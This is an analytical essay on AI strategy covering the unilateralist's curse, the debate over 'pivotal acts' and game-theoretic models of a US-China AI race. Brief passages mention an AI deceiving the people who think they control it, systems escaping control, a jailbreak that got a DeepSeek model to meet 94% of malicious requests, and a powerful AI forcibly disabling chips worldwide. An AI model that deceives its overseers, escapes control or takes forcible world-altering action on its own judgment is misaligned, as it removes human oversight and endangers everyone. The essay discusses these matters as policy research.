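Honest actors can lose out to dishonest ones. A laboratory that keeps to a pause while its competitor secretly trains a better model falls behind. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a similar case in which five nations could each carry out a risky project to cool the planet. Four agree to hold a vote and abide by it. The fifth wants to vote too, but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the fifth nation might be left out of the vote because it hasn't accepted the sacrifice the others have made, and because exclusion might give it a reason to change its mind, but they don't settle the matter.

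Keeping cooperative norms does not require trusting everyone. Without lying or committing sabotage, a company can refuse a deal it can't check, guard its servers against a competitor and tell the public that the competitor cheated. The disagreement is mostly about retaliation. In 2016 Christiano was willing to hurt someone who had wronged him and expected to get away with it, even if he gained nothing directly. He later became mostly unwilling to do this unless the other person had accepted the penalty beforehand, for example by signing a contract or putting down a deposit. He had never thought that maintaining a reputation for retaliation justified unlimited threats. For example, he would not bomb Moscow over an invasion of Latvia on the theory that a sufficiently vindictive policy guarantees peace.

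Deposits and contracts suit companies better than states. They only limit the loss, so an honest laboratory may still fall behind a dishonest one. How much that matters depends on whether the dishonest laboratory can turn its lead into lasting dominance before anyone notices.

People can have reason to keep their word even if they will never meet again. This matters because they usually keep it in the expectation of meeting again, and they may not if AI could end human control next year. A reply in the discussion under Christiano's essay mentions a case that philosophers call Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in exchange for payment on arrival. Once in town, the traveller has nothing more to gain by paying. If the driver can tell beforehand that the traveller would refuse to pay, the driver leaves. The traveller therefore has to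 be someone who would pay in order to survive, even though the two will never meet again.

Cooperation depends on each side being able to tell whether the other will keep its word, and AI developers can only partly do this. Staff move between the big American companies, so each company has a fair idea of what the others would do. American and Chinese officials know much less about each other's AI projects, which is one more reason for them to start building trust before a crisis.

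The time objection is harder to answer when cheating would make the cheater too powerful to punish. A company that expects to control the world's only superintelligence has no later penalty to fear. But its rivals may foresee this and can act against it while it is still weak. That threat gives an ambitious company some reason to accept binding limits in advance, but it would offer little protection against a company whose rivals had noticed nothing.

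### When anyone can act alone

Bostrom and colleagues identified a problem, the unilateralist's curse, that can arise even if every actor is honest, unselfish and unbiased. It can occur whenever several actors could each take the same step without the others' consent.

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but until then hardly any had. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland. The opinions of people who thought rabbits were a bad idea had no effect, because one person who disagreed could import them alone.

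In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each actor's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. If the step is harmful, most actors will see that, but the one who overestimates its value the most may not, and that actor decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overrated the prize. Consulting more people normally improves a judgement because the average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate moves further from the truth as the number of people grows.

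If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful act, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p is 10%. With five groups, the chance that all five refrain is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that somebody acts is 41%. With twenty groups it is 88%. The last column below gives the chance that the same groups would approve the act in a majority vote:

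| Groups able to act | At least one acts | A majority approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | Less than one in a million |

These figures assume that the groups' errors are independent. If all twenty groups relied on the same forecast, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a harmful act would be near 10% with or without a vote. AI developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their errors are probably partly correlated.

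With AI, the curse applies to building dangerous systems as well as to hostile acts. A group may sabotage a laboratory because it is the most optimistic about what sabotage will achieve. A company may launch a system that its competitors would have held back, because it is more optimistic than they are about safety. The curse also works in reverse when any single actor can block something useful. If one state refuses to ratify a treaty that needs every signature, the most pessimistic estimate determines the outcome, and that state has the same reason to doubt its own judgement.

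Existing institutions often keep the unilateralist's curse from doing harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, pointed out that a researcher with a promising but possibly toxic malaria drug should usually pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such dangers. Markets even need entrepreneurs who believe in ideas that most people think are worthless. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he gave future AI as an example of all three.

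Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. The simplest is for the actors to share what they know, which may settle the disagreement. But the actors may not know who the others are, the information may be dangerous to spread, and well-informed people often still disagree.

If talking with the others fails, an actor can correct its own estimate by asking how good the step would be if that estimate were the highest of all, since only then does its decision make a difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for a case in which the true values of possible steps and the errors in judging them both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. Two actors should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should require 1. Few real decisions come with numbers like these, but the required estimate clearly rises, and rises quickly, with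 the number of actors.

An actor can also keep its own opinion but let a group decide. It could defer to laws and customs that limit acting alone, or call a vote among everyone able to act. If communication is impossible, it could act only if it believes a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove most of the damage, because the decision would depend on one person's estimate rather than the highest of many. Laws help less when the actors are in different countries, because if every state defers only to its own law, the most permissive state decides for all of them.

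### When the majority is wrong

All the remedies that rely on a group fail when most of the group is mistaken. Suppose five groups could each carry out a beneficial act, and each has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If anyone may act alone, the chance that at least one will do it is 92%. If they decide by majority vote, the chance falls to 32%.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues who could have leaked them presumably thought it wrong to do so, and the remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose would have required him to keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly that lone action has usually helped, citing people such as Harriet Tubman, who led slaves to freedom, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983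 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. On this view, conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, so another rule against acting alone would mostly slow progress.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that this could be true of the past. They suspect that people are more likely to remember lone actors who succeeded than those who failed. They also suggest that if other pressures made people too timid, the curse may have done good by offsetting them. And a wider vote might have supported Ellsberg, since many outsiders would have wanted the papers published. One commenter on the dissenting essay added that Ellsberg's colleagues were hardly neutral judges, because many had taken part in the policies that the papers exposed.

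The historical examples support dissent, rescue and refusal better than they support drastic acts imposed on everyone. Petrov's decision was an act of restraint. Tubman would have done little damage to bystanders if she had somehow been mistaken. A person who publishes evidence that an AI company is hiding a danger resembles Ellsberg. Other people can examine that evidence before anyone acts on it, whereas someone who attacks the company's computers acts without giving them that chance.

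Choosing who should vote is also difficult. Bostrom and colleagues noticed that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act harmful. This problem is serious for AI because people who think nobody should build superintelligence do not usually found companies to build it, so a vote among the leading developers would overrepresent optimists. Including governments, independent scientists and the public would make the vote fairer but much slower.

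### The argument for a pivotal act

Cooperative norms are hardest to defend when one group could end the danger by itself. A careful laboratory might build the first AI that can outperform people at almost everything, and believe that it controls the system, while a careless competitor is within a year of having something similar. Should the laboratory use its AI to stop the competitor and everyone else from building such a system?

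Yudkowsky defined the term "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a reference website. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), it caught on only after MIRI published a series of conversations about AI in 2021. At first "pivotal" covered any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. An edit in late 2021 narrowed "pivotal act" to actions that make a large positive difference on that scale. The definition is strict so that people cannot apply the term to any research slightly connected to safety. A delay of a few years does not qualify unless somebody has a plan to turn it into lasting safety. A pivotal act does not have to be hostile. One Arbital example was an AI that gave human researchers the equivalent of decades or centuries to work on safety while little time passed outside. But the dispute is mainly about acts that forcibly stop other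 projects.

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that such an act is needed because knowledge and chips spread. He estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leading developers all hold back, they gain time, but weaker ones eventually catch up unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. Building only weak and harmless AI doesn't stop the next developer either. He concludes that the first developer to reach this capability must use a powerful AI for some very large task that prevents everyone else from building a lethal one, while there are still few competitors.

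He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because any AI able to stop every other project in the world would be powerful enough to be dangerous. The group would therefore have to learn to control it first. His usual example is a system that disables AI chips all over the world. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate roughly how much power the task would take. He set a low standard for success and would accept a powerful AI that could do the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

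Chips and algorithms do spread, and a safe system in one laboratory does not make the next laboratory careful, but the figure of five more developers within two years is unsupported. If it is right, six groups would soon be in the same position, and each would have to judge whether its own AI was under control. The group most likely to act first is the one that most overrates its control, which is the unilateralist's curse with human survival at stake. Yudkowsky's own warning from 2008 also fits this case well, since a handful of people would be taking power over everyone else in the sincere belief that everyone will benefit.

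### Critch's reply

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized the idea that a laboratory with a safe AI should forcibly shut down all the others. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed this, and many more who joked about it in ways that were hard to interpret.

He first criticizes the intention's effect on the group that holds it, which starts long before the group has an AI capable of the act. The group has to hire people who are comfortable with a hostile stance toward the rest of the world, and other institutions become reluctant to work with it. As the group grows, its members know one another less well and start to suspect any colleague with ordinary opinions of disloyalty to the plan. If the group does acquire a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. In terms of the break-even condition, the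 plan adds to the risk for years before it has any chance of reducing it.

Critch then argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. He accepts that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, and that somebody will probably build it if other projects continue unchecked. People making this argument usually say that the leading *group* allows those projects to continue, but Critch would say that the *world* does. It is then no longer obvious that the leading group must do the stopping. A company on its way to very powerful AI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can then help to regulate the technology.

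Critch agrees that humanity should have some means of shutting down dangerous AI hardware in an emergency, but he objects to AI developers planning to build and use it themselves. If a developer has such a plan, its competitors will probably hear of it, if only because staff change jobs. They will then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will take more risks to get ahead. The plan would also have an AI direct a huge forcible intervention, and that AI might be deceiving the people who think they control it.

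Critch offers no data for the prediction about hiring and internal suspicion. Groups with secret and dangerous missions sometimes hold together for years, as wartime weapons programmes have. The effect on competitors is easier to believe because it requires only that they look after themselves. The objection to the inference is correct, since a need for someone to stop dangerous projects does not establish that a particular company should, but it does not settle whether anyone else would.

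### If nobody else will act

One of Critch's readers replied that people who talk about pivotal acts are imagining a world much like the present one, in which they fear extinction and most institutions don't. The reader argued that telling them that stopping dangerous AI is the United Nations' job is no use if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. The reader shared Critch's dislike of aggressive lone action, but thought that defenders of pivotal acts were just much more pessimistic about persuading anyone, rather than making a logical mistake.

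Another objection is that refusing to act forcibly may not be the safer choice. It makes a laboratory less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster may be more likely to follow. Some also worry that if pivotal acts become shameful to discuss and one turns out to be necessary, the people who attempt it will be improvising. This is a fair argument for discussing pivotal acts openly, which is compatible with Critch's view that companies should not hold plans for them.

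The evidence since 2022 gives some support to Critch on persuasion. By the autumn of 2026, a US Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on rogue AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky recounts that proponents of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, and he pointed out that a ban in one country would not be enough. They later added a limit on chip exports to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his words might have had some effect. None of this amounts to a halt, and the institutions may still move too slowly. But a group that planned in 2022 to act alone because outsiders would never listen would have been relying on a belief that now looks too strong.

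Critch's alternative is to make the large change without a lone actor. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he defines a pivotal process as one in which many states and companies each carry out part of a change that makes the world safe. His example is a much more secure internet with a distributed means of shutting down equipment that rogue AI is using. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed this system on everyone, but a pivotal process if one group designed the equipment, others built it and each country decided to install it. The change would come piece by piece, and no participant would seem about to take over.

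Critch supports his argument with Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. Both think a pivotal act by a single actor would be dangerous. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody must learn to control a very dangerous AI, while Critch concludes that the work should not fall to a single actor.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the shutdown equipment, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. A process shared by many states could still end in coercion, and a badly designed one could give a central authority enormous power. Critch had conceded that the coordination would be very difficult and did not predict that humanity would manage it. He claimed only that trying would be safer and more feasible than planning for one institution to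 act alone.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about how safety usually comes about. In the comments on the 2022 post about the meaning of "pivotal act", one participant doubted that heroic acts are how complex systems usually become safe, and challenged others to name a pivotal act from the past. Another answered that AI is too new for history to offer much guidance, and that humanity will die unless someone uses new technology to stop dangerous systems from spreading. The first then gave the example of a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection. A heroic intervention might save a failing reactor, but most of the safety comes from those layers. Many partial protections might also be enough for AI if several of them together would slow a dangerous project until governments could respond, and no single group would then have to decide for everyone else.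 They may not be enough if a single failure anywhere would be fatal.

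## Racing or holding back: what strategic models show

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence can try to build its own first. Racing here means putting speed ahead of caution to build it before a competitor does. This is usually an adversarial stance, even though it breaks no treaty and damages no servers, because the racer hopes to become safe by beating someone. Many supporters of racing accept that superintelligence could kill everyone but still think racing is the safest choice available.

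### The case for racing

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Superintelligence could open a similar gap much faster, since billions of automated scientists might make a century of military progress in under ten years. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would then be decisive even against a nuclear power, and that a few months might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

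He did not expect China to stay behind. In ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres. American companies also guarded their algorithms so badly that China could steal whatever it lacked. A Chinese victory might be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup, but a ruler with an obedient robot army would not need them.

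Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead is the best way to make superintelligence safe, because the leader can use part of it to pause. For example, it could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it can still control its systems, which is possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see how much it could gain by breaking it. He would rather have the United States win and then enforce safety rules on everyone else, as he thinks it did with nuclear non-proliferation.

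Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a more cautious case through two imagined futures. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead, mostly because they have kept advanced chips from China, and they set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies on both sides then feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It supports talks with Chinese experts about safety but expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead.

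Anthropic has some evidence that it matters who leads. As of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluations. In tests by an American government centre, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't make them false.

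A lead in the AI race makes people safer only if the leader uses it to be more cautious. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner simply assumed the leader would do so. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right aims.

### The case against

Critics of racing often accept its supporters' assumptions and argue that those assumptions make a race too dangerous. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, suppose that superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear state. China and Russia would then have strong reasons to stop an American project before it finished. They might use cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, gambling that the United States would not answer with a full nuclear attack. Katzke and Futerman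 cite a war game about an AI race in which the countries falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence would do, but then it would have nobody to race against. Keeping the project secret is unlikely to work, because it needs enormous data centres and power supplies. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but they would then have to be very close behind, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work. Good security doesn't solve the problem either. It would stop rivals from keeping up by spying, but they may then decide that force is the only option left.

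Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about control. A steady lead would give rivals time to copy the technology or intervene, so only a sudden leap in capability is likely to bring dominance. A sudden leap also gives engineers the least time to check whether their control methods still work. If it does produce an obedient superintelligence, the few people who run it will be more powerful than their country's courts and legislature. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. This last argument is incomplete, because supporters of racing can reply that China is already a dictatorship, while an American project only might lead to one.

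Rendall and colleagues are less sure about war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power attacking the other over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also point out that nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles, so two countries could each go to war believing it was the stronger one.

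Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that obedient AI would remove only one of several dangers. People could still use it to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, and competition could push societies to hand more and more decisions to machines. Protecting against these dangers depends on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however fast the technology advances.

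Supporters of racing often say that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a lot of safety research consists of tests that show when a developer should stop. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer can handle a higher level of capability than it has reached. A test can show that a developer is about to reach that limit, but the warning is useless if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If a race doubles the speed of progress, it also halves the time researchers have with each generation of models.

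They also doubt that the winner would dominate. Suppose AI improves through a long series of levels. A country at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. To dominate, a country would need to get far ahead and stay there, even as its rivals stole its models or trained their own on its outputs. An intelligence explosion might open a large enough gap. But it would also make the systems more likely to escape control, and then no country would have the advantage.

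### Is anyone else racing?

The case for racing assumes that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. In mid-2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no real race was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies gave their models away. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues also doubted that China was racing, and still saw none of the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. They noted that the United States had allowed some sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, which a government determined to win a race would be unlikely to do. They also quoted the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

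Anthropic disagrees, saying that the Chinese Communist Party is "highly motivated" to lead in AI and that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. Both accounts could be right, because a country can want the world's best AI industry without betting everything on superintelligence. Public behaviour is also weak evidence about a secret programme. Aschenbrenner himself wrote about what China would do "if and when" it woke up to the technology.

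America's behaviour may influence whether China races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since a country that sees its rival racing may conclude it must race too. They think no state is ever certain that its opponent will race no matter what, and they do not say what a state should do if it were.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Game theorists study how the best choice for one actor depends on what others choose. In the simplest model of an AI race, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Many supporters of racing describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is a dominant strategy, meaning that each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both states therefore race, although both would have preferred that neither did.

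In a trust game, a state does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state can gain by changing course alone. Which one they end up with depends on what each expects the other to do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum move from one game to the other in stages. The numbers below are the payoffs to one state, and only their order is meant seriously:

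| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of a race do not change the game by themselves. In the second row, racing alone still has a higher payoff than mutual restraint, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third row, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and gains if its rival races. Only the last row is a trust game, and only on the assumption that states can cooperate well enough to make mutual restraint much more valuable. Supporters of racing doubt that assumption, and the tables can't settle whether they are right.

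The payoffs also determine how much trust a state needs. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. In the last row, holding back is worth 5q on average and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is above one third. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, which lowers the threshold to one ninth. This is why they think verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. If the payoffs were closer together, a state would need to be much more confident that its rival was holding back.

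Katzke and Futerman accept that a selfish state may sometimes race at the risk of human extinction. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control, so it will go ahead. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton's colleagues wondered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

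In this example, even a state that didn't share Compton's view and cared only about itself would do better to hold back if American restraint, together with an agreement, reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

### A model with four outcomes

The mathematical study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, competing teams decide how much safety to give up for speed. They give up more when they are close together, when losing would be worse, and when they know more about one another's progress. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that a little less caution would put it ahead.

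Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, built on this work to ask when a moratorium would serve a state's own interests. In their model, states choose between racing and pausing, and a catastrophe can be worse than losing the race. Dung is one of the seven authors, so the paper is not wholly independent of the critics above. Another author is Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

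The model has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard, and five quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between them. It is 0 when they are equal.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale. Both states pay it, whichever of them built the system.
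- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.
- s is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, and its chance of winning rises from P to

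P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B))

For two equal states with σ = 0.1, the boost is 1.5, and racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. The racer has to weigh this gain against the 15% chance that its victory ends in catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues then work out how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. Let L be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If the rival is pausing, the state should pause too when

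C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

If the rival is racing, the state should pause when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

A state with a large chance of losing needs a larger C before it will pause, so the laggard is always the harder one to restrain. Comparing both thresholds for both states gives four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What is stable | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Both fear losing more than catastrophe |
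| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each will pause if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | The frontrunner is confident and the laggard is desperate |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe is so costly that racing makes no sense |

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give Preemption when C is below 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a less reliable advantage. Reducing W to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 lowers them to 0.8 and 5.9.

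A capability gap offers some support to both sides of the debate, because it makes it easier for the frontrunner to hold back alone but harder for both states to hold back together. Suppose the frontrunner is 0.2 ahead and would win 88% of the time if both paused. It will then pause whatever the laggard does once C passes 1.4, whereas an equal state would need a C of 8.9. This fits Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead allows caution. But racing would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, so the laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, and the outcome is Subversion.

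In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reach a similar conclusion by analogy. Two people face a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race. They conclude that the United States should become more willing to cooperate as China catches up. Many Americans drew the opposite lesson when DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025.

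One objection is that AI has momentum, so each step ahead is worth more than the last. Goldstein and Salib answer that momentum gives a country reason to race harder when it is already winning, but that extra effort gains the least when the two countries are level, and the rival can easily match it. Their argument is much weaker if Anthropic is right that America can get one or two years ahead, because the analogy then implies that America should race.

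### A simplified game

In an illustrative game that does not come from Roussel and colleagues, two equal states each choose to race or pause. A state that races alone always wins, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Each racer adds an independent 15% chance of catastrophe, so the risk is about 28% if both race. In the published model, only the winner's safety level counts, and a mutual race carries a risk of just 15%. Counting both racers' risks makes sense if the loser might still build a dangerous system later.

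As before, a win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C. One state's average payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 1 − W/2 | 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.7225(1 − W/2) − 0.2775C |

The number 0.7225 is 0.85 × 0.85, the chance that neither racer causes a catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything, so W = 1. If the rival pauses, racing pays when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means that C is below about 2.33. If the rival races, racing pays when C is below about 2.83. The game therefore changes as C rises:

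| C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.08 | −0.15 | Racing is always better |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.33 | −0.38 | Each should do what the other does |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.60 | Pausing is always better |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma and the middle row is a trust game. If losing is less terrible, states hold back at much lower values of C. With W = 0.5, racing dominates only when C is below 0.67, and pausing dominates when C is above 0.92.

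C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat. When W = 1, a C of 2.33 means that the drop from defeat to catastrophe is 2.33 times as bad as the drop from victory to defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials with the Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Such officials have a C near zero, so they will race. Anyone who thinks human extinction is several times worse than living under a foreign power should pause in this game, even if they are just as selfish as those officials.

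Trust matters only in the narrow band where C is between 2.33 and 2.83, and within it the trust a state needs falls sharply as C rises. At C = 2.4, a state should pause only if it is at least 85% sure that its rival will too, but at C = 2.7 a 24% chance is enough.

The band is narrow partly because, under a pause as defined here, both states stop cutting corners but one of them still builds superintelligence and dominates the other. A pause works the same way in the published model. Under a lasting ban, neither state would win. Suppose each state valued staying independent under such a ban at 0.8. Racing against a rival that kept the ban would then be worthwhile only if C were below 0.33, while the threshold against a racing rival would still be 2.83. The trust game would cover almost the whole range previously covered by the prisoner's dilemma. A permanent ban may therefore be more attractive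 to states than a pause that only postpones the contest, even if it is harder to enforce.

### When only one side believes in the danger

Now suppose that W = 1 and the two states disagree about C. One state, the believer, puts C at 10, while the other, the sceptic, puts it at 1. The believer pauses whatever the sceptic does, because 10 is above 2.83. The sceptic races whatever the believer does, because 1 is below 2.33. The result is a 15% chance of catastrophe and an 85% chance that the sceptic dominates. Using its own value of C, the believer expects a payoff of −1.5, compared with 0.5 if both had paused.

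The believer can't easily deter the sceptic by threatening to race if the sceptic does. A credible threat ought to work, because the sceptic would get only 0.08 from a mutual race. But carrying it out would reduce the believer's own payoff from −1.5 to about −2.4, so a sceptic who knows how frightened the believer is has no reason to take the threat seriously.

Persuasion works better because the sceptic will pause once its C passes 2.33, even if it is still less worried than the believer. This gives the believer a selfish reason to share evidence about dangerous behaviour in its own AI systems. The believer could also make losing less frightening. If a binding agreement between the two states to share the benefits of superintelligence brought W below 0.6, even a sceptic with a C of 1 would no longer gain by racing against a pausing rival.

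Supporters of racing would instead advise the believer to race. A careful state with a lead might win with a risk of only 5% and then stop the sceptic, cutting the total risk from 15% to 5%. This is the most persuasive form of their argument, but it works only if the winner can stop everyone else, which makes it a plan for a pivotal act by a state. If the sceptic carried on anyway, the total risk would be about 19%, compared with 15% if the believer had never raced.

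The United States and China can each portray the other as the sceptic about AI's dangers. Anthropic cites thin safety testing at Chinese laboratories, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's attitude. A government that wrongly believes its rival doesn't care about the danger will not offer a deal.

### What the models leave out

The 15% figure is the weakest number in the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Fifteen per cent is a reasonable compromise between these estimates, but they cover the danger from AI in general. The figure in the model should be the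 extra danger of racing compared with careful development, which the model treats as perfectly safe. Someone who thinks careful development is nearly as dangerous as racing should use a much lower figure.

The choice makes a large difference. In the simplified game with W = 1, the thresholds are:

| Risk added by each racer | Racing dominates below | Pausing dominates above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | C = 9.0 | C = 9.5 |
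| 15% | C = 2.33 | C = 2.83 |
| 30% | C = 0.67 | C = 1.17 |

People who fear AI most have the least reason to race, at least while their own project would be as risky as their rival's.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the cost of catastrophe, C, as higher. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit in Britain and the safety institutes that several countries founded afterwards. Much of this is evidence that people think a catastrophe is more *likely*, which the model represents with the safety level s rather than C. Either change would favour a pause, but it is unclear how far public worry affects a government's decisions. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of the model for general readers from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose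 from racing. It argues that a moratorium can be in a state's interest but does not predict one.

Adding players makes restraint harder. In the simplified game with three equal states, a state that races alone gives up a one-in-three chance of winning, compared with one in two when there are two states. The cost needed to deter it from racing while the others pause rises from 2.33 with two states to 3.44 with three and 4.33 with five. Roussel and colleagues think two players are a fair approximation for now, because two countries have so much of the world's computing power and talent.

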